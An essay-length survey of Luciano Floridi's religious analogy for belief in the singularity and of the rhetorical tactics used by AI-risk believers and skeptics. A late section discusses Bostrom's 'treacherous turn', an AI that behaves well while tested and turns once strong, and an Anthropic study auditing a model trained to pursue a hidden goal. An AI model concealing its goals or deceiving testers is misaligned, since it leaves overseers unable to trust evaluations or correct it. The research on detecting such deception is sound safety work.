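Floridi's other church, the AItheists, consists of people who think computers cannot think even in principle. He summarizes their argument as follows: computers only manipulate symbols, which is not thinking, so AI does not exist and can cause no problems. He presents them as people so irritated by "singularity nonsense" that they overreacted. The one AItheist he discusses by name is Searle, who had reviewed his book *The Fourth Revolution* and taken him for a believer in true AI, which Floridi denied. Floridi does not quote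 Searle or anyone else concluding that computers cause no problems.

Floridi held that both churches dominate a pointless debate and drown out more reasonable voices. He cited Turing, who wrote in 1950 that the question whether machines can think is "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Turing's views give Floridi little support, because Turing dropped the question to ask what machines could do, and in a talk the following year he said people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

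In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, the version he wrote for the magazine *Aeon* in 2016, Floridi compared the future of AI to a dark room, where people can panic about monsters or turn on the light to avoid bumping into the furniture. The comparison implies that the light will reveal only furniture. Floridi added that good philosophy is "almost always in the boring middle". In *Unknown Future, Repeated Present* (2022), Micaela Simeone compared the imagery in Floridi's and Bostrom's writing and examined how each writer shapes what readers think about humanity.

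### His arguments against the believers

Without the mockery, Floridi's article contains four objections.

Floridi first considered people who say only that *if* superintelligence appeared, humanity would be in deep trouble. He agreed, but said the same would be true if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. This is a fair answer to anyone whose whole argument is that conditional. But since Floridi agreed that superintelligence would be very dangerous, his case depends entirely on it being too improbable to matter.

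Others say that superintelligence *could* appear. Floridi answered that this shows only that the idea contains no contradiction, which is also true of many crazy ideas. In a longer version of his answer, *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022), he borrowed Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot orbiting the sun, whose existence no one can disprove but which no one therefore has reason to believe in. The objection defeats the appeal to mere possibility. But nobody has described how a teapot would have got into orbit, while Good and Chalmers described a mechanism that would produce superintelligence, so the objection does not apply to them.

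Floridi also accused believers of starting from real problems, such as job losses, and jumping to fantasy. He could not see how a program that parks a car would develop into a mind. In the 2022 version he wrote that existing machines have zero intelligence, and that adding zeros never gives more than zero. That argument assumes its conclusion, because no single brain cell understands anything, yet enough of them together make a mind.

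Floridi's last target was Moore's law. He quoted a joke from *The Economist*, which calculated that turkeys, having grown from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to more than 30, would dwarf the planet in 6,000 years. Like Modis before him, he argued that growth that looks exponential may level off. He avoided Modis's mistake by not estimating where computing would level off, but he also gave no reason to expect that it would do so below human intelligence.

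Floridi called true AI "utterly implausible", mainly because scientists hardly understand the brain and have no idea how to begin engineering intelligence. Like Allen and Greaves, he assumed that people must understand intelligence before they can build it, and the success of language models weakens that assumption. Floridi can reply that language models are not intelligent, but he would still need a separate argument that unintelligent machines cannot be dangerous in the way believers fear.

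### How far his position is a middle

Floridi himself thinks that ordinary digital technology is changing how people live and think of themselves, and that the danger lies in how people use it. He made this point with a pun, saying that the problem is not HAL but H.A.L., "Humanity At Large". The table compares his view with those he attributes to the two churches.

| | Singularitarians | AItheists | Floridi |
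|---|---|---|---|
| Is a thinking machine possible in principle? | Yes | No | Yes, in the sense that it involves no contradiction |
| Is one likely in the foreseeable future? | Yes | No | No |
| Should people plan for superintelligence? | Yes | No | No |
| Does ordinary digital technology raise serious problems? | Yes, and they take these as a sign of what is coming | No | Yes, and these are the ones that matter |

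Luciano Floridi agrees with the AItheists on the two central questions of the dispute, whether superintelligence is coming and whether to prepare for it. He also wrote in 2015 that he agreed with "much" in Searle's AItheism. He differs from them mainly over the importance of information technology, which is a reasonable disagreement but about a different subject.

By 2022 Floridi had moved further from the middle. He criticised experts for saying that true AI will not come "yet" or "for a long time", which he thought conceded too much. If they were right, he wrote, people should panic at once. He compared true AI to a calculation that would take longer than the life of the universe, which is logically possible but will never happen. Many skeptics would not go so far. In the same article he reworded the first dogma to cover anyone who thinks superintelligence "likely or at least not impossible".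 That would put many cautious people in the Church of Singularitarians, and Floridi himself stays out only by distinguishing the possible from the plausible.

Floridi's most original idea is that AI has separated agency from intelligence, because machines now do successfully, without understanding anything, what only intelligent beings could do before. He compares them to a dishwasher, which gets dishes as clean as a person would but by a different process. He expects machines to take on more and more tasks, including some beyond human ability. But one of those tasks may be designing better machines, so the reply to Searle, that an intelligence explosion would not need a machine that understands anything, also applies to Floridi.

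Floridi gave a partial answer in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (2016), a *Financial Times* article. He argued that machines succeed because people rebuild the world to suit them, as carmakers build factories around their robots. A machine that depends on prepared surroundings cannot easily run out of control. Industrial robots support this argument better than language models do, since the models learned from text that people had written for one another. Floridi could reply that putting that text online prepared the surroundings for them, but he would then have to admit that much of the world is already prepared.

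### The plate of aubergine

In 2013 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said many people in AI expected a computer to pass the Turing test within five years. In the test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Floridi promised in his 2015 article to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test competition, before July 16, 2018.

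No program did. The bet was even safer than it sounds, because the competition's rules reserved the gold medal for a program that could handle sound and pictures as well as text. The organisers stopped holding the contest after 2019 without ever awarding the medal.

Floridi drew a broader conclusion from these failures, writing in the *Financial Times* that there had been "no progress". His example came from the 2015 contest, where a judge described a car that would not go into a parking space "because it was too small" and asked which was too small. The program that won that year's consolation prize answered that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. In 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, Floridi wrote that programs were still failing in the same way, with tricks from the 1960s. Language models now answer such questions easily.

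Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran the Turing test on language models in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge talked for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of young person, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. They picked it 36% of the time without that instruction, and picked ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

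Turing predicted that average judges would be wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes. In 2016 Floridi described a stricter standard, that the judge cannot tell the difference 70% of the time, and GPT-4.5 also met that. An essayist in The New York Review of Books doubts that most people who announce a pass have used Turing's real test, and suspects they mean only that readers cannot easily recognise AI-written text. Jones and Bergen did use Turing's setup of one judge and two hidden partners, although a longer conversation with an expert judge would be harder to pass.

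Floridi had always said that passing the Turing test is necessary for intelligence but not sufficient, so the passing result does not refute his view that machines are not intelligent. But he had also used earlier failures as evidence that AI was getting nowhere, and by the same reasoning, passing is evidence of progress.

### What Floridi has said since ChatGPT

Generative AI has not changed his mind about intelligence. In a 2025 interview with Public Seminar, he said Searle's criticism "absolutely" still stands. He imagined a person and a machine on opposite sides of a transparent screen, assembling a million-piece jigsaw puzzle. The person sees a picture emerge and supposes that the machine understands it, but the machine has only the blank backs of the pieces to work with and matches their shapes. He called the belief that such machines understand a new "animism", like seeing wishes and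 plans in trees. Unlike the religious comparison he made in 2015, this one applies to people who think a chatbot understands them, whether or not they expect a catastrophe.

Floridi went further at a supercomputing event in Rome. According to Adnkronos' *Floridi sull'AI*, he said the facts had already settled the question of how intelligent AI will become, because language models solve problems without needing to be intelligent. He expected the next models to be better still, and thought the open question was who would control the electricity, chips and data centres. On this view, no performance could show that he is wrong about intelligence, so his own thesis is irrefutable in the sense in which he applies the word to believers in the singularity.

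Floridi remains opposed to slowing AI down. In *Luciano Floridi* (2026), he told the Argentine journalist Jorge Fontevecchia that people should adopt it intelligently and critically rather than try to brake it. In May he had discussed Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica humanitas*, with the Catholic newspaper Avvenire. According to its article *Il filosofo Floridi* (2026), he agreed with the pope that the technology is not neutral and needs governing, but he rejected a ban.

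His explanation of the belief has changed. In 2015 he liked to think that singularitarians were often sincere, though he warned against trusting people with money at stake. In late 2026 he called the theory of an AI apocalypse the sum of disinformation, propaganda, interests and greed, according to *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda* (2026), Instituto Humanitas Unisinos' translation of an interview in the Spanish newspaper *El País*. Faith and greed are different explanations that need separate evidence, since someone who expects the end of the world may give up money to prevent it, but a salesman who does not believe his own warnings will not.

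### How the comparison spread

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence reached the same idea separately. In his 2016 blog post *Future of AI 5*, he called the belief "Singularism" and described it as "science expressing itself as religion". He added a link to Floridi's article after a tweet pointed him to it. Lawrence suggested that some people who have given up religion are still uncomfortable with the finality of death, and that the singularity gives them a day of judgment, with immortality through brain uploading as heaven and killer robots as hell. He offered this as a plausible guess, without evidence from believers.

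A few people have welcomed the comparison. In 2017 the engineer Anthony Levandowski, who had worked on self-driving cars at Google, announced a church called Way of the Future, devoted to an AI godhead. Most believers in the singularity were never involved with it.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace belief in the singularity and six related movements to twentieth-century eugenics. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which mostly hope to improve or replace humanity through technology, or to safeguard its distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that the effort to build AGI continues a search for utopia, accompanied by fears of apocalypse. They also argue that engineers test a product against its intended use, and that a system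 meant to do everything has no definite use to test it against. People who reject the historical account can still accept this second argument. Grouping the seven movements together hides their disagreements, since many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals, work that does not depend on the singularity.

By 2025 the religious vocabulary was common in the press, and writers applied it more to company heads than to authors and philosophers. James O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) describes technology "prophets" who present a godlike superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Antonio Diéguez's *El apocalipsis* (2026) places AI alongside war, climate change and authoritarianism in a renewed story of the end times that draws on old religious imagery. The headline of Filosofía & co.'s *Francesc Torralba* (2026), an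 interview with a Catalan theologian, calls technologists the new messiahs. A Brazilian column, Veja's *Dario Amodei defende moderar IA, mas sua turma quer "dominar o mundo"*, asks whether the head of Anthropic is a prophet of the apocalypse who will betray his own cause.

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher on the United Nations' expert panel on AI, says in elDiarioAR's *El filósofo que asesora a la ONU sobre la IA* that apocalyptic talk is a problem, perhaps a bigger one than the technical limits of today's software. Yet his panel's first report, published in July, recognised the danger of losing control of AI, and such warnings still have to be checked, even by people who dislike their tone.

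### Description, explanation and refutation

When the comparison to religion is used as a description, it only has to be accurate. Geraci compared texts, so a reader can check the parallels. They may be useful to know about, because a community with founders, a special vocabulary and a deadline may treat doubters as traitors, whatever it believes. Yudkowsky himself warned in *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult* (2007) that any group with a cause tends to become more like a cult unless its members resist.

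The comparison needs evidence about people if it is meant to explain why they believe in the singularity. If fear of death produces the belief, people who fear death more should hold it more often, and believers should mostly expect to be saved. Lawrence's guess fits hopeful believers such as Kurzweil, who has written about his wish to live long enough to live forever, but it fits poorly with those who think AI will probably kill them. Kurzweil also rejects it as an explanation of his own belief. He wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that he came to his view by studying trends so that he could time his inventions, and had not been looking for a substitute for religion.

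Accurately describing belief in the singularity as a religion, or explaining why people hold it, doesn't show that the singularity will not happen. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A man may believe that his house is on fire because he is anxious, and still be right. Yudkowsky made the point more sharply in *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* (2007), using the example of flying saucer cults. Such cults would exist whether or not aliens were visiting the Earth, so their existence is almost no evidence either way.

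Probability theory makes the point exact. Let S be the claim that a singularity will happen and R the observation that believers in it behave like a religious movement. Then

P(S | R) / P(not S | R) = P(S) / P(not S) × P(R | S) / P(R | not S)

The existence of an apocalyptic movement around superintelligence changes the odds that superintelligence is coming only if the movement was more likely to form in one case than in the other. People have formed such movements around many subjects, and would probably have formed one around superintelligence whether or not it was coming. If so, the movement's existence hardly changes the odds.

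A skeptic can still use the explanation in a more limited way. Many people take the singularity seriously because Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk did. If such prominent figures would have believed in it anyway, for psychological reasons, their belief is poor evidence. The skeptic would still need to answer the arguments for the singularity.

Skeptics can also supply the missing step by pointing out that prophets have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. If 200 such prophecies had been made and all had failed, the rule that Yudkowsky used for coin tosses would give the next one a 1 in 202 chance of coming true. This argument has weight, but it depends on grouping AI with religious prophecies rather than with, say, warnings about nuclear weapons, which came from people who understood how the weapons worked. The record is also biased, because if a prediction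 of human extinction had come true, nobody would have survived to record it.

Another good reply for proponents is that the religious checklist fits too many things, including Floridi's own warnings. In the Public Seminar interview he says that humanity is depleting its resources and heading for disaster, that "there is a war to win", and that people must act now. In 2022 he called climate change "our biggest existential threat". These statements have the urgency, the struggle and the threatened catastrophe that he found in the three dogmas. That doesn't make climate change a matter of faith, because the evidence for it comes from physics and measurement. Believers in the singularity are likewise entitled to have their evidence examined.

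### When a belief cannot fail

Floridi calls singularitarianism irrefutable because, he says, neither reason nor evidence constrains it. He repeats in Scienza in rete's *L'intelligenza artificiale come progetto umano* that people who "believe" in AI hold visions too abstract to refute. This is wrong as a general charge, because some proponents have made predictions with dates close enough to check easily. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030, and Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, a date Floridi mocked for falling just after Kurzweil's eightieth birthday.

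The charge that belief in the singularity is religious is reasonable against people who say only that superintelligence will come "one day", since no failure could count against that claim, and against people who postpone the date each time it passes without becoming less confident. But an undated claim can be tested if its supporters name other results that would count against it, such as a long period in which better AI fails to speed up AI research.

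The philosopher John Danaher drew a subtler comparison with religion in *Why AI Doomsayers Are Like Sceptical Theists and Why It Matters* (2015). Skeptical theists answer the problem of evil by saying that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so even terrible suffering is no evidence against a good God. Danaher saw the same reasoning in Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which a dangerous AI behaves well while it is weak, because it knows that people are testing it, and turns on them once it is strong enough. An AI's good behaviour is therefore no evidence that it is safe.

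Danaher thought the claim that no observation can reassure anyone about a machine could support either of two conclusions. The argument may be flawed, because it would leave people unable to learn from experience in a whole area of life. Or it may be sound, in which case people have another reason to be afraid, because they would not see the danger coming.

How serious this is depends on how well a dangerous machine can hide the danger. Suppose a tester thinks a machine is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a safe machine always passes the test. A pass then lowers the probability of danger from 50% to only 49% if a dangerous machine would pass 95% of the time, but to 9% if it would pass 10% of the time. Evidence can therefore bear on the claim that a machine might be deceiving its testers, as long as somebody can build tests that catch deception.

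Researchers have begun to test whether hidden goals can be detected. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams, who did not know the goal, to investigate. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its inner workings or training data, did not. A much more capable machine might hide its goals better, but a believer who says it would defeat every possible test makes the claim that it has hidden goals unfalsifiable again.

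## How each side discredits the other

Both sides have several ways to dismiss a belief without answering the argument for it, and calling it a religion is one of them. In his 2016 report, Eden wrote that scientists often disagree in public, but that critics of concern about AI were doing something less usual by arguing that there was nothing to discuss. He wrote that their criticism "delegitimises the debate". By 2026 people on each side were saying this about the other, and investors, campaign donors and government officials had joined in.

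### Answering a film plot

Several of the fallacies on Eden's list come from films such as *The Terminator*, in which a hostile machine hunts people down. A critic can easily reply that computers do not hate anyone, but Eden found that nearly all careful authors also reject the robot uprising. They fear indifference instead, as when farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because customers like bacon, or when hunters wiped out the sea mink without setting out to do so. Eden cites articles in *The Guardian* (2014) and *Ars Technica* (2015) whose writers, he says, attributed film plots to authors who had distanced themselves from such plots.

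He also objects to critics who treat a request for precautions as hostility to technology. He compares such requests to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain genetic experiments, drew up safety guidelines and recommended that the research continue.

Believers also pick easy opponents. In *The Three AI Pills* (August 2026), Mowshowitz describes people who call AI worthless because it sent them to a closed shop or recommended the wrong number of pizzas. Such people exist, but refuting them does not answer Thorstad's argument about diminishing returns or Chollet's about bottlenecks.

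Critics may reasonably discuss a film when the other side has brought it up. Eden notes that Hawking and his co-authors used one in their 2014 warning about AI. Critics may also fairly correct a popular fear, as long as they don't present the correction as a refutation of Bostrom.

### Luddites, doomers and deniers

In January 2016, after an online vote, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award for 2015 to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. According to Eden, the think tank called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" and "innovation killers". The AI researcher Stuart Russell later replied that this was an odd use of the word, since it would also cover Turing and Bill Gates. The one testable claim behind the award is that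 such warnings hold back useful research, which could be true even if the warnings were correct.

"Doomer" confuses the exchange more, because it covers so many people. Duffy (2026) reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected to lumping all critics of AI together as "doomers". The word can refer to someone who wants a worldwide halt to AI development or to an executive who warns of catastrophe while building the technology, and an argument that answers one may not answer the other.

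In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, lists dozens of insults that skeptics had aimed at people who warn about AI, including "technophobic", "paranoid" and "AI weenies". But he had coined a hostile name himself, "AI risk denier", in 2015, and the 2021 paper adapts its definition of denial from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial. He reserves "denier" for people who reject every concern about AI, even about systems already in use, and accepts "skeptic" for those who doubt the danger of superintelligence, since nobody can test a system that does not exist. Few prominent critics fit his definition of a denier. Gebru and Floridi, for example, have written at length about the harm that existing technology does.

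Mowshowitz sorts people in a friendlier way, by which "pills" they have taken. Someone who has taken the AI pill takes seriously what AI can already do. The AGI pill adds the belief that AI will soon do much more, and the ASI (artificial superintelligence) pill adds the belief that it will do nearly everything better than people within their lifetimes. Mowshowitz calls it unreasonable to take none of the pills or only the first. In *The Matrix*, the source of the image, a pill lets the hero see the world as it is, so the image suggests that anyone who refuses a pill is failing to see something rather than disagreeing. That is fair for the first pill, because anyone can check what today's systems do, but not for the other two, which are forecasts.

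Mowshowitz concedes to people who doubt superintelligence is coming that the AGI pill alone justifies most of the measures under serious discussion in 2026, such as outside audits and safety tests of unreleased models. If he is right, the two sides could agree on these measures without settling the larger dispute.

### Surveys that treat disagreement as error

Yampolskiy's 2021 survey sorts more than thirty objections into six groups, from "too far" in the future to "we can always just turn it off", and answers many of them. Before that, it explains why people object. According to the survey, some are not experts, some are "wrong experts" who build AI but do not study its safety, and others have not read the literature or have money at stake.

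If outsiders know too little and most AI researchers know the wrong things, only safety researchers are left to judge the danger. Few people choose that work unless they already think the danger is serious, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Yampolskiy still cites it as a consensus. When skeptics point out that most AI researchers are not worried, he answers that the number of people who believe something does not make it true. Either argument could be reasonable alone, but to use both he needs to explain why agreement counts as evidence among safety researchers and not among AI researchers in general.

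Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, went further and classified skeptical views "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", with categories such as the "Crux of Time Illusion". This scheme has no category for an objection that might be right. They also promise to reveal the skeptics' motives, then admit that they cannot say in good faith whether any skeptic has a hidden one.

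### Who profits from fear, and who from doubt

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, divided the people who warn about AI into "Baptists" and "bootleggers". The terms come from Prohibition, when Baptists wanted to ban alcohol on principle and bootleggers made money from the ban. Andreessen's Baptists are naive believers, and his bootleggers are opportunists, such as executives who hope that regulation will shut out their competitors. He had no category for people who are well informed, sincere and right. He also suspected anyone who receives a salary or grant for spreading alarm.

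A related charge is that fear is marketing. Gizmodo complained in April 2026 that AI executives had told Congress how frightening their technology was while trying to sell it to the government. Jacob Coxon anticipated the charge when he resigned from Anthropic that September. In his farewell note, he warned that AI could kill everyone and added, "This is not a marketing stunt", according to Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*. Duncan, a software engineer, argues that the public should think twice before trusting what alumni of the community around Yudkowsky say about AI. He cites the community's history, including what he calls abusive experiments and race science.

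Proponents make the same kind of charge against skeptics. Yampolskiy compares AI developers with tobacco and oil companies, and argues that people whose careers depend on building AI will find it hard to accept that it may be unsafe. Wright (2026) gives an example in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*. The investor Brad Gerstner praised Anthropic on a podcast for holding back Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and cited the decision as evidence that the industry needs little regulation. The podcast's host disclosed that Gerstner's company has stakes worth billions in Anthropic and OpenAI.

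A commercial interest in AI can lead people to raise alarm, which makes a product sound powerful and may bring in rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow. The same interest can also lead them to offer reassurance, which keeps regulators away. Knowing that a speaker has a commercial interest is therefore little help in judging whether the message is true.

A speaker's motives matter more when he asks for trust than when he offers an argument that others can check. For instance, Anthropic has a stake in its own reputation, and it redacted much of the evidence for METR's assessment of how fast the company's research was moving. Outsiders cannot examine that evidence, so they have good reason to be cautious about the assessment, but Anthropic's stake would not be a reason to reject a calculation that anyone can repeat.

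In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (April 2026), Mowshowitz asked both sides to presume honesty. He wrote that everyone he knew of who claimed to fear extinction did fear it, and that most who claimed not to were also telling the truth. He sometimes accuses people of not believing what they say, but thinks such an accusation should require a great deal of evidence.

### Baum's comparison with tobacco

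Seth Baum, the director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked what would happen if a company deliberately promoted doubt about superintelligence. In *October Newsletter* (2018), he summarised two papers he had just published. *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* considers whether people might spread doubt to avoid regulation or protect research funding. The second paper is about misinformation on superintelligence and recommends preventing it from spreading.

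Tobacco companies are his main precedent. From the 1950s they encouraged the public to think the science on smoking and cancer was unsettled, so that governments would have no reason to act. According to Scientific American's *What Can Be Done about Pseudoskepticism?*, chemical and tobacco companies also helped create a group called Citizens for Fire Safety. The tobacco industry used a consultant to promote flame retardants in furniture, which drew attention away from the cigarettes that started the fires.

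Baum did not claim that this was already happening with AI in 2018, when he found no advertising campaigns and few personal attacks. One exception was an article by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who quoted a comparison of Bostrom with Donald Trump and later apologised for it. But Baum saw reasons to expect trouble. Large companies were trying to build AGI, and some also controlled the search engines and social networks where people would read about it. The experts best able to judge the danger would often be the ones creating it, as if tobacco growers had been responsible for studying lung cancer.

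The analogy is weakest on evidence, because medical researchers had data on smokers, while nobody has observed a superintelligence. Baum admitted that scientists were less likely to reach a consensus on superintelligence than on climate change, which follows from fairly simple physics. Without a settled finding, an observer cannot recognise manufactured doubt from its content and needs evidence of its origin, such as payments or internal memos. The lack of a settled finding also makes it hard to say which claims about superintelligence are misinformation.

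Unlike cigarette makers, who denied the danger in public, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have warned of catastrophe for years. Baum had already suggested that companies might express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as oil companies advertise their care for the environment.

His warning about political money has held up better than his warning about doubt. AI investors and executives now spend heavily against regulation, but they don't always deny that AI is powerful. In Wright's example, Gerstner agreed that releasing Mythos would "wreak havoc" and still opposed more government control. Companies that can argue this way have little need to convince anyone that superintelligence is impossible. Many academic skeptics have nothing to gain from deregulation, and the comparison with tobacco is unfair to them unless someone finds evidence that they do.

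### The charge of distraction

In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues answered an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that talk of imaginary powerful minds drew attention away from harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. Two months later Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, said that concerns like Gebru's were less "existentially serious" than machines taking over.

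An older version of the charge comes from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared fear of superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy repeat the reply that companies are spending enormous sums on more capable AI, while nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. According to this reply, a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

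Scott Alexander used a different analogy in 2021, imagining someone who argues that climate change already causes hurricanes and wildfires, so nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100. He printed a reader's objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* that future climate change is more of the same process, while today's narrow AI may never lead to superintelligence. The reader is right that the analogy assumes a connection that skeptics dispute. But Alexander's basic point still holds, because a present harm is not evidence against a later one.

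*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't cover grants or the time lawmakers spend on AI, both of which are limited. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy go too far when they say the two concerns never compete. Critics have a fair complaint if they can name a budget or a bill that lost out.

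### Who has to prove what

Each side also tries to put the burden of proof on the other. Thorstad asks believers for unusually strong evidence. Mowshowitz wrote in August 2026 that there was "no good case" against investing far more in AI safety, which leaves opponents of the spending to make that case.

People can also shift the burden by the way they describe a scenario. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who said that doomsday scenarios depend on a long series of steps and that the failure of any one would prevent the disaster. If there are six steps and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six is

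0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12

Yampolskiy prefers to count the many separate routes to disaster. If there are ten independent routes and each has a 2% chance, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

Both calculations are correct, but their results depend on how each side divides up the scenario. A skeptic can lower the estimate by adding required steps, and a believer can raise it by adding alternative routes, unless they also adjust the probabilities.

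How much evidence is enough depends on what someone proposes to do. Suppose that a precaution costs C and lowers the probability of a loss L by an amount d. On average it is worth taking if

d × L > C

A modest research programme can pass this test on weak evidence, but a worldwide halt to AI development costs far more and needs a much stronger case. The rule stops being useful if somebody treats the loss as infinite, because then the smallest reduction in risk would justify any cost. The rule also applies to developers. A company that calls a dangerous model safe to release must support that claim with more than the fact that nobody has proved the model unsafe.

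### Party and industry politics

Until 2023 most of these exchanges were between authors and researchers. That year "effective accelerationism", a movement for building AI as fast as possible, gained followers among engineers and investors. Andreessen argued similarly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), where he called deaths that AI could have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, "a form of murder".

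In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, its chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The company reinstated him less than a week later (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home*, 2026). Some investors blamed the firing on effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and had links to board members. Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's backers, called it the board members' "religion". These critics were replacing the board's stated motive with one they had inferred.

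The accelerationists gained influence in the second Trump administration. The watchdog group Revolving Door Project reports that Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen's firm until November 2024 and then became a White House adviser on AI. David Sacks, the president's "AI and Crypto Czar", recruited him. Krishnan left in June 2026. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would suit it, the same charge Andreessen had made against the bootleggers.

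In February 2026 the administration barred Anthropic from federal contracts. According to Mother Jones' *After the attack on Sam Altman's home* (2026), the company had refused to lift its ban on the government using its model for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract the same day. The quarrel was over military use and did not depend on anyone's view of superintelligence.

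AI money now supports both sides of the debate over AI regulation in elections. Wright reports that by April OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $50 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes AI regulation and the candidates who support it. Anthropic announced in February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour safeguards. Because the companies disagree with one another, critics cannot expose a single interest shared by the whole industry.

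The dispute does not follow party lines closely. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill. That September the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to test advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of control. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate it effectively. These questions did not mention superintelligence, and most people's concerns are about jobs and relationships, so the figures do not measure how many voters in either party expect a singularity.

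For years critics had treated the believers' term "superintelligence" as a sign that the speaker belonged to a fringe. In September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump also promised never to "stifle" AI. An official could now use the word while opposing nearly everything that Yudkowsky wanted governments to do.

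### Blame for the attack on Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, at OpenAI's headquarters. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), federal officials said he was carrying a document about humanity's "impending extinction" in which he wrote of killing Altman. Duffy reports that his lawyer said he had been in a mental health crisis.

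The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that the man had posted 34 messages over about two years on the public server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI. A moderator had warned him about one of them. Stop AI, another group that opposes advanced AI, said that he had asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would. Both groups condemned the attack.

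People blamed their existing opponents. Altman mentioned an "incendiary article", *The New Yorker*'s investigation of his conduct, published that week. Mother Jones noted that he gave no evidence of a connection. Krishnan wrote that the "doomers" should look at what they had "helped incite". The website Garry's List also blamed the newspapers and politicians who had taken warnings of extinction seriously. This is a clear example of what Eden meant by delegitimising a debate, because it treats giving those warnings a public hearing as part of the danger.

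AI executives had issued many of the same warnings. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) observed that AI was being described in existential terms, "including by its own creators". Even after the attack, Altman called fear of AI "justified". If talk of extinction incites violence, the companies are partly to blame.

Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* went beyond the blame others offered and asked why believers stop at petitions if AI really threatens everyone and the right action is whatever prevents the most harm. This argument also assumes that violence would reduce the danger. Mowshowitz denies this, saying that nothing hurts the cause more, and adds that violence would be wrong even if it worked. The same reasoning would also count against anyone who warns of a great evil, including opponents of abortion or nuclear weapons. The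 article also counted a second incident that weekend as an attack on Altman, although an OpenAI spokesperson said that nobody had been targeting his home.

Critics often cite Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *Time* as proof that the movement is violent. He proposed an international ban on large AI training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. Liron Shapira, a PauseAI member who hosts a debate programme, recalls that Andreessen seized on the word "airstrikes". Shapira correctly replies that Yudkowsky was describing how states might enforce a treaty. Enforcement by states is very different from a private attack, but critics can reasonably find the proposal alarming because Yudkowsky also accepted some risk of nuclear war.

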